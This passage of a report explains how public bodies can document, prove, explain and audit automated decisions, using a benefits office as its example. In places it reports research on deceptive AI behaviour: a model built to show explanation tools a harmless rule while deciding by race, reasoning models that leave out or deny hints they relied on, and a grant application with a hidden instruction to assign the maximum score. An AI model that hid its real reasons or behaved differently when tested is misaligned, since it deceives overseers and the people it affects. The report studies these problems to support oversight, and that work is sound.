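Most of the evidence on how well people complete these cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold found in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) that 66% of the site's three million models and 71% of its one million datasets had a card in September 2026. They counted any card file, whether or not it had useful content.

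Documentation for AI models is often thin. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found information about datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and safety risks for 10%. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that about 60% of 100 model cards covered uses the model was not meant for. It also reports that usage information appeared under 97 different headings, which may explain why software misses it.

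Of the same 100 cards, more than 90% described the model's architecture and how its developers evaluated it. About 65% mentioned safety testing and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The GovAI Coalition's vendors were similarly vague about training data and test results. Their products are closer to the benefits office's situation, because few models on Hugging Face are used to make decisions about people.

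Developers may have a commercial reason to document their models better. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the additions were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. But Mamirov and colleagues report that developers rarely update documentation after major changes to a model, so a card should name the version it describes. Otherwise, a buyer may rely on test results from a model the vendor no longer supplies.

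### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

All these records depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. Publishing the source code may not solve this, because with machine learning the code may show only the learning method and not the rule it produced. Even if the rule is published, a claimant could still wonder whether the office used it in her case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues 2016, published in a law review in 2017) proposes proving that an office followed its rule in a given case without revealing the rule.

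They want to prove procedural regularity, which means that an organisation made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. It has four conditions:

- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

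The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that anyone can keep a copy of. The benefits office would make one as follows:

1. It saves its rule as a file, *r*, containing the trained model and the instruction to investigate the 1,000 highest scores. It also generates a long random number, *k*.
2. It joins the two and calculates a hash, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *k*). A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.
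3. It publishes *c* in an official gazette before the year's claims arrive.
4. If a court later orders disclosure, the office hands over *r* and *k*. The court's expert calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one. If the office has changed a single digit of the model, the two will not match.

The random number stops people from working out the rule by guessing. Without it, someone could hash a list of likely rules, such as "investigate anyone with two changes of address", until one matched the published hash. If an office can't or won't open its commitment, outsiders can see that it has failed to do so, and a court can assume that the missing file would count against the office.

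So far, the office has only shown that it had the rule on a certain date. It could have committed to one rule and used another. To rule this out, it also commits to the claims it received and the list of claims it selected, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed claims, produces the committed list. The proof lets people verify this without revealing anything else.

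A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who could not tell the balls apart would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. In many proofs about software, the prover turns the calculation into equations, and the checker tests them at random points where a false result would almost certainly show up.

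The same method can prove some facts about the rule itself. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender showing that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

### The visa lottery

Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department's software puts each country's applicants in random order and selects from the top of the list. The department initially announced wrong results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think they got their visas by secretly helping the American government.

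Publishing the code would not settle these suspicions. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. Publishing the applications would expose people who want to keep their plans to emigrate private.

Kroll and colleagues would have the department publish a commitment to its software well in advance, and another to the applications. The software would calculate the random order from a starting number, called a seed, so that an auditor could repeat the draw exactly. To keep the department from choosing a convenient seed, officials would combine a number drawn at a public ceremony with one the department had committed to earlier. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners.

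The department could still cheat in one way, by inventing applicants and giving their places to people it favoured. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to rule out and suggests methods from secure electronic voting.

### What a proof leaves open

Robodebt could have passed a test of procedural regularity, because a government can apply an unlawful formula consistently. The benefits office could also prove that it used the committed model on every claim, even though the model flags honest claimants in group B more often. If the tax office sends the wrong income, the proof will still show that the benefits office calculated the score correctly from the income it received.

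Kroll and his co-authors accept that a consistent procedure can carry out a bad policy. Their method is best at ruling out secret interference, such as an official adding a personal enemy to the list or changing the rule after seeing who has applied. Such interference is the main worry in a lottery and a serious one in selecting people for tax audits. Benefit claimants have more to fear from a bad rule or bad data, so an office with a limited budget should measure its error rates before it pays for cryptography.

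Proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it, which is a minor problem for a simple score but a large one for a language model. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 claims would keep one machine busy for more than three months. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

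### Remote attestation for grant applications

Bicakci proposes relying on secure hardware instead. The proposal concerns a public funding agency that uses a language model to score grant applications before a human panel decides. The agency wants to keep its scoring guide secret so that applicants don't write for the model, but an appeals board has to be able to check what happened. The process would work like this:

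1. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring guide, prompt and software in a public log.
2. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the server's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip hashes what the agency has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outside verifier compares this with the published hashes. This check is called remote attestation.
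3. Software removes hidden text from the application, because an applicant could write "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. It keeps hashes of the original and cleaned versions and reports anything suspicious.
4. The sealed environment signs a bundle containing those hashes, the chip's report, the time and the model's output. The agency stores it in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

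The appeals board could then confirm that the agency had scored the right application with the approved model and had not changed the score afterwards. As with a zero-knowledge proof, this check would not show that the score was fair. An applicant would know that the agency had followed its secret guide but could not challenge the guide's contents.

Bicakci did not test the proposed design on real applications or measure its cost. The design requires trust in the chip maker and in whoever maintains the list of approved models. Bicakci would prefer that an independent body maintain the list.

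The hardware is a weaker point than the proposal suggests. Bicakci mentions forgery mainly as something a hostile state might manage, but in October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD's protected environments. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which an agency with its own data centre has. The evidence would therefore be more convincing if an independent host ran the server.

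### What language models add to the record

Suppose the benefits office gets a language model that reads each flagged claim, looks up the rules and drafts a recommendation for the investigator. The recommendation depends on the documents the software retrieved and on the whole prompt, including standing instructions from the vendor that the investigator never sees. The office has to save the text of those documents, because a link may lead to a newer version of the rules by the time someone appeals.

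Records should identify the model's version as well as its name, because a supplier can change the model without changing the name, and the office may notice only when the recommendations start to look different. The contract should give the office a dated version and require the supplier to warn the office before withdrawing it, since nobody can rerun a decision once the version behind it is gone.

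Even the same version can give different answers to the same prompt, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Recording the random seed helps if the supplier lets the office set one, but differences in how the supplier's servers process requests can still change the result. The office therefore has to keep the original output. Rerunning the model can still show how much the result depended on chance. If the model recommends stopping the payment in 12 of 20 runs on the same file, the claimant's bad result was partly luck, and the reviewer ought to know that. The office should also save any reasons the model gave, although they may not be the real ones, as the next section explains.

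AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps themselves, make the record harder to follow. One agent might assign a check of a claimant's income to a second agent and a review of her bank statements to a third, then combine the results. Each may keep its own log, perhaps at a different company and with a clock that is not synchronised with the others. According to Solozobov, such logs typically record what an agent did, such as changing a database entry, but not why it was allowed to. The software should attach the same case number to every step and record the instruction, the tool used, the response and who authorised the step.

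Solozobov also compared four kinds of system on six types of evidence, including the inputs, the decision logic and any human override. Fixed rules produced five of the six without extra logging. Systems combining machine learning with rules produced three, machine learning with a human reviewer produced one, and teams of AI agents produced none. These scores are Solozobov's judgement about typical designs, not measurements, and careful logging would improve many of them. They suggest that an agency replacing fixed rules with agents should budget for much more record-keeping.

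### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, as adopted in 2024, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works in use. Vendors and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Vendors must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market.

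These rules will apply to uses such as public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. So far, the Act has had little visible effect on how developers document their work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million cards on Hugging Face, along with discussions and change histories, and found only about 1,500 records that mentioned it. The cards among them mostly stated who was responsible for complying rather than how anyone had complied.

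Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The Act does not expressly require the log for a benefits score to record the threshold or what the investigator saw. An office could therefore keep a technically valid log and still be unable to reconstruct a decision.

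The six-month minimum is also too short for many disputes. The office could have deleted the log of the claimant who was flagged in March a week before she appealed in September. She could argue from the Act's reference to the system's purpose that the office should have kept the log longer, but a fixed rule would protect her better. The office should keep the full record of a decision until the deadline for challenging it has passed and any appeal is over.

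## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Good records let a benefits office reconstruct why its software flagged a claim. The claimant cannot do much with pages of log entries, so somebody has to turn them into an explanation. What the explanation should include depends on how she wants to use it.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three uses for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a different result. Correcting an error is worth adding as a fourth because it requires so little information. Suppose an office tells a claimant that her score was high partly because she changed address twice last year. That may be enough for her to understand the decision. To correct an error, she also needs the dates of the two moves, which might show that the office counted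 one move twice.

She may instead accept that she moved twice but argue that moving house should not count against anyone. To argue this, she needs the office's reason for using address changes, its evidence that they are correlated with faulty claims, and the law that allows it to use them. This information would not help her avoid an investigation next year, since her landlord may sell the flat again and she could have to move. An explanation could help her do that if the deciding factor were something she could change, such as sending in a form late.

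### The dispute over the GDPR

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made solely by software. Article 22 restricts such decisions, with limits covered in the section on human review. Where a contract or the person's consent permits one, the organisation must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the result. No article is called a right to explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding.

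Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, started the argument by predicting that the EU law would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a reader could tell which facts counted most and whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

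A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR guaranteed much less. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which an organisation can do at any time, from explaining why it reached a particular decision, which is possible only afterwards. They read the law as requiring only the general explanation, and called this a "right to be informed". A bank would have to tell applicants that it considers repayment history, but not that two missed payments led it to reject their application. Their best evidence was that an earlier draft had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, which legislators seemed to have left out on purpose.

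Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both papers had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved." They considered a right to such information a right to explanation, whatever it is called. In their view, the information must be meaningful to the person receiving it, who is presumably not an engineer. They would judge it by whether it at least lets her use her legal rights, for example by helping her decide whether she has a discrimination claim. They opposed a fixed format, such as a list of main factors, because it might rule out useful models that could be explained in another way. Without a fixed format, however, the deployer first decides what is meaningful, and a person who disagrees has to complain or sue.

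Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that a legal right to an explanation would help many people. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, they warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which rights to information take the place of remedies. They reviewed several well-known scandals and found that the GDPR's rights would often have done little for the people harmed. One reason is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm often comes from how a system classifies a group. They would put more effort into building better systems and letting regulators and campaign groups examine a system as a whole.

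For years it was unclear whether European law gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale called the relevant provisions a "strange mishmash of texts" that different countries might read differently. European regulators issued guidance that recommended more than a strict reading of the provisions required. According to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the guidance suggested that organisations explain how they built any profile they used and why it was relevant to the decision. But this was advice on good practice, and *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) still described a narrow right to explanation as one that "potentially exists".

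### A refused phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the law on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company replied that this was a trade secret.

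In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which did not let her understand her score. It had also sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it said she had already received enough information, even though the company had given her nothing more since the ruling.

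A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what CK would need:

- the personal data about her that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account

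The EU court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The company has to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. A company cannot use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

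When an explanation involves a trade secret or someone else's data, the judges left it to a regulator or national court to inspect the disputed information and decide how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was involved, and the judges held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance like this.

The judgment comes close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The court found the right in Article 15 and reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is to let people give their view and contest the decision. The right covers the individual result as well as the system, so the distinction Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew between the two no longer limits what people can ask for. The court did not answer Edwards and Veale's main objection, that an explanation may not help. The right also still depends on Article 22, so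 it may not apply to an office whose staff really do make the decisions.

The court also did not require the expert's full list. CK can use the ordinary right of access to check the data about her, but she has no guaranteed way to check that the explanation is true. This matters because the company's first account did not match the assessment that lost her the contract. In practice, only a regulator or court that can see the real calculation will catch a plausible but false explanation.

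The right is also slow to enforce. CK first won in court more than five years before the EU judges ruled. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### Article 86 and American credit notices

Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024) gives people a right to explanation that covers some decisions the GDPR misses. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most high-risk uses, including public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need only be made "on the basis of" the system's output, so the right would cover a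 caseworker's decision to stop a payment after reading a score. It does not cover decisions based on a formula too simple to count as AI.

It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still lists that as the Act's general starting date. But the right depends on the high-risk category, and the rules for high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A claimant scored by an older system could therefore wait years to use the right.

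American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, either in the refusal or when the applicant asks for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that used a scoring system must name factors it actually scored, and cannot just tell applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pointed out in 2022 that complex models are not exempt, so a lender cannot lawfully use a model if it cannot work out the reasons for a refusal.

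The commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who just passed, or those on which they fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

The notices work best for correcting errors. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute what is wrong. She will find it harder to contest the lender's rule. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, and it never has to justify counting residence at all. Edwards and Veale cite the history of credit as evidence that a right to information does not necessarily produce fair treatment or an effective remedy.

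### One score, explained two ways

Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with a points formula. Every claim starts with 10 points. The office adds 15 for each change of address in the past year, 10 for each late form and 5 for each change in who lives in the household. It investigates any claim that scores 50 or more:

score = 10 + 15 × address changes + 10 × late forms + 5 × household changes

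A claimant with two address changes, one late form and one household change scores 10 + 30 + 10 + 5 = 55, so the office investigates her. The office could explain its decision by listing how many points each fact added (feature attribution), or by telling her what would have had to be different for it not to investigate (a counterfactual explanation).

| Fact | Points it added | Score with one fewer | Result |
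|---|---|---|---|
| Two address changes | 30 | 40 | Cleared |
| One late form | 10 | 45 | Cleared |
| One household change | 5 | 50 | Still flagged |

Her moves added the most points, but the counterfactuals show that sending the form on time would have cleared her, which a reader might not realize from the points alone. They also show that the household change made no difference on its own. If the office counted one move twice, she can see that correcting the record would end the investigation.

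For a formula this short, anyone can do the sums. For a complex model, software has to search for the answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define a counterfactual as a statement that a person received score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have received score *p′* if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Given a case *x*, a model *f* and a desired score *y′*, their method looks for an altered case *x′* that minimises

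λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part penalises altered cases that miss the desired score, and the second penalises those that differ a lot from the real person. The number λ sets how closely the altered case must match the desired score. The search only requires putting cases into the model and reading the results, or at most calculating how the score responds to small changes, so the claimant never has to see how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000.

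Someone still has to decide what counts as a small change. One fewer move and one fewer late form are each a single step, but it is easier to return a form on time than to avoid moving house. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. They also allow for changes that go together, such as a higher income and the new career that would bring it. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that this gives the deployer considerable power, since it picks which of many possible changes to mention and may not know which are realistic.

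A counterfactual about a past decision also doesn't guarantee the outcome of a future one. If the office goes back to investigating the 1,000 highest scores, the threshold will depend on everyone else's claims, and a claimant who posts every form on time could still be in the top 1,000. The office might also change the formula. It should tell her that 45 points would have cleared her this year, without promising anything about next year.

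Neither explanation gives a reason why a change of address is worth 15 points. The office may have found that people often forget to update their rent after moving, or somebody may have guessed the number. Renters move more than owners, and people leaving a violent partner may move several times in a year. The claimant could understand her 55 points perfectly and still not know whether the rule is lawful, whether it finds errors, or whether it treats her group worse than another, which only an audit would show. The office should attach its reasons and evidence for each factor.

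### Explanations that disagree

Even the points in the table depend on a choice. They compare the claimant with someone who had no moves, late forms or household changes, but the office could compare her with the average claimant instead. Suppose the average is 1.5 address changes, 0.2 late forms and 0.5 household changes, which gives an average score of 37. Her score is 18 points higher, and the difference breaks down like this:

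| Fact | Compared with zero | Compared with the average claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 30 | 15 × (2 − 1.5) = 7.5 |
| Late forms | 10 | 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 |
| Household changes | 5 | 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 |

The late form is now the main reason, although neither the formula nor the claimant has changed. Both columns are correct. American lenders can likewise change the main reason by choosing which applicants to use for comparison.

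Explaining a complex model requires further choices. LIME, a method published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff among players in game theory. It adds the facts of a case one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose the office adds 20 points only when a claimant has both an address change and a late form. Whichever fact is added second accounts for all 20 points, so SHAP assigns an average of 10 to each. But removing either one would take away all 20, so a claimant who reads "10 points" would underestimate how much filing on time would have lowered her score.

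In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors ran six attribution methods on the same models and found that the methods often ranked the factors behind a prediction differently. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met this problem at work. Many picked a favourite method or relied on rules of thumb, because there was no accepted way to settle such disagreements.

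This matters more when the person explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation want different things, a situation that *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) addresses. An engineer looking for a bug has no reason to fool herself, but a lender that fears a lawsuit can try several explanation methods and send the most harmless answer without stating anything false.

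A dishonest deployer can build a model that hides its real rule from LIME and SHAP, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and co-authors showed in 2020. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people, and the researchers trained software to tell the two apart. Their model judged real defendants from the COMPAS data by race alone but used a harmless factor on artificial cases, so the explanations often wrongly attributed its decisions to that factor. The trick worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way. An outsider can guard against such deception by testing the model on real records. A claimant does not have these records, but a regulator can demand them.

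### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation is itself a simpler model that approximates the original. If the two always agreed, the simpler model could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and those people are hard to identify.

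Rudin also disputes the argument that opaque models are worth using because they are more accurate. Goodman and Flaxman assumed that models that can represent more complicated relationships are harder to interpret. Rudin accepts this for raw images and sound, but argues that for ordinary records such as age, income and past offences, a carefully built simple model is usually about as accurate as a complex one. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and number of prior offences. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire of more than a hundred items and a formula that Eric Loomis was not allowed to see.

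A vendor cannot easily charge for a model that fits on an index card, and Rudin regards this as one reason opaque models persist. Readable rules are also easier to game. A more serious objection to simple models is that even a small loss of accuracy affects real people. Suppose the complex model finds 300 of the 500 serious errors a year and the points formula finds 290. The office would miss ten more faulty claims and, because it still carries out 1,000 investigations, would investigate ten more people whose claims were sound. This seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that every claimant can check, though it might not be if the gap were 100 claims.

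Rudin suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for such decisions when a readable one performs as well, which would require the office to compare the two. That is a reasonable duty for public bodies, and an office could meet it by publishing both models' results. Meeting this duty would not make the rule fair or even lawful, as Robodebt showed.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

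Experiments suggest that making a model readable does not by itself help people catch its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors (2021) asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who saw a clear model with few factors were better at working out what it would predict, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, such as overlooking something odd about an apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted them.

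Explanations can also make people too trusting. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. When the advice included an explanation, people became more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In later studies using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced this excessive trust when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

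The participants were people taking advice, so they resemble caseworkers more than claimants. The maze results still suggest why a claimant may do better. She knows how often she moved and can check "two address changes" in seconds, while a caseworker would have to look it up. This favours explanations that list the facts in a form the person can check. Privacy International, a campaign group, asks for something similar for gig workers in its March 2026 recommendations, *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*. Companies would tell workers where each input came from and how much it mattered, even if only as high, medium or low. If a company cited an intermediate result such as a "risk score", it would also have to explain how it calculated the score. For models that nobody can explain in ordinary terms, Privacy International suggests showing pairs of similar cases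 that produced different results.

### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can write out reasons for a recommendation in clear sentences, but those reasons may not describe what led to it. For example, the model that drafts recommendations for the benefits office might write that it advises stopping a payment because a bank transfer in April looks like undeclared wages. It produces that sentence in the same way as any other text, by predicting likely words, whether or not the transfer led to the recommendation. Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it describes what led to the recommendation.

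In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now nearly two years old, and the test used planted hints rather than real material such as a benefits file, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows that a model can give a sensible explanation that omits something it relied on.

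Iván Arcuschin and co-authors looked for the same problem without planting anything. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs with the smaller GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet using extended reasoning. It is encouraging that more capable models contradict themselves much less in this way, but they may still leave out things that influenced their answers.

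In the most relevant experiment, published in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models choose which job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details such as a description of the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% between otherwise matching applicants of different race or sex, generally in favour of Black and female applicants. The models inferred these characteristics even from clues such as the college someone had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. A rejected applicant who received that reasoning could not tell from it that race or sex had played a part.

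Asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (January 2026), William Walden extended the experiment with hints and found models that denied using a hint even when they were allowed to use it and their answers showed they had done so. A caseworker therefore could not rely on the model's answer about whether an applicant's nationality had affected its advice.

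Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, people are entitled to know the principles that the deployer actually applied. A model's explanation of itself, however fluent, does not meet that standard without evidence that it is accurate.

Researchers are also trying to read the model's internal calculations directly. A language model consists of millions of small units called neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood individually, contrary to the standard view that each one mixes unrelated concepts. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, when he treats positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes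 two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings hold for other models, they would give investigators much better components to analyze, but they would still fall far short of giving a claimant a reason she could use. A neuron that responds to irregular income may not have changed the advice in her case, because many neurons contribute to every word. Someone would have to trace those contributions, switch some of them off to see whether the advice changed, and connect the result to a particular entry in her file. Karvonen and Marks did something related when they removed the signals for race and sex inside their models, which reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5%. That is useful to a vendor or an auditor, but it would not have told any applicant why she was rejected.

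For now, the benefits office can learn more by changing the file. It could run the model 20 times on the claimant's full records and 20 times with the April transfer removed. If the model recommends stopping the payment in 12 runs with the transfer and 3 without it, the transfer affected the recommendation, regardless of the model's written reasons. A caseworker can then ask the claimant about the transfer. If it was her sister repaying a loan, it was not wages, and the office has no reason to stop the payment.

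## Auditing a system for error and unequal treatment

Removing one bank transfer from a claimant's file can show whether the transfer affected her result, but only an audit can show whether the software makes more mistakes about her group than about another. How much to trust the audit depends on who pays the auditor and which records the auditor can see.

### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, employees examine their own organisation's system. In a commissioned audit, the deployer or vendor hires an outside firm. Independent audits come from people with no financial tie to the organisation, such as regulators, academics, journalists and campaign groups.

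| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, training data and staff | Whatever the client agrees to | Often only outputs and public records; regulators may be able to demand more |
| Independence | Auditors work for the organisation | Auditors depend on the client for fees and future work | No financial tie |
| Who sees the result | Management | The client, which usually decides what to publish | Usually the public |

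Professionals usually class audits as first-, second- or third-party, but people use these terms inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some would call a consultant a third party even when the company under review hires and pays them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes such contractors as second parties. A company can therefore advertise a "third-party audit" that it paid for and controlled. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the scope of the audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

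Independent auditors have found problems that official testers missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without comparing demographic groups. It began comparing them only after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The institute then found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people.

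### An internal audit in five stages

Outsiders usually arrive after a system has already affected people. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit for companies to complete before launch. Auditors compare the product with principles the company has already declared, such as fairness or privacy, in five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and hardly touch the software.
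2. **Mapping.** They record who built each part, interview those people and draw up a map of the system. They also start a list of possible failures and their effects, a technique from safety engineering.
3. **Artefact collection.** They use a checklist to see whether the engineers have produced the expected documents, including datasheets and model cards. If some are missing, the auditors may require the engineers to write them.
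4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail by giving it difficult or unusual cases. They then chart each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the declared principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers, and compile a design history and a summary report. Management decides whether to launch.

If the benefits office's vendor followed this method, interviews during mapping might reveal that nobody remembered why the model counts changes of address. In testing, the auditors could submit pairs of claims that differed only in changes of address. The repair plan might then remove the input or require evidence for it.

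Raji, Smart and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the auditors conclude that the company could launch it after training it on more varied faces and asking customers to opt in. The other is a tool for predicting child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project. The paper does not report a trial on a real product.

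"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" does not specify how close two groups' error rates must be for auditors to accept them, and it concedes that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, led Google's AI ethics team and lost their jobs within about a year of its publication, after a dispute over another paper, which criticised large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she disputes, and that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that a company can silence its own reviewers.

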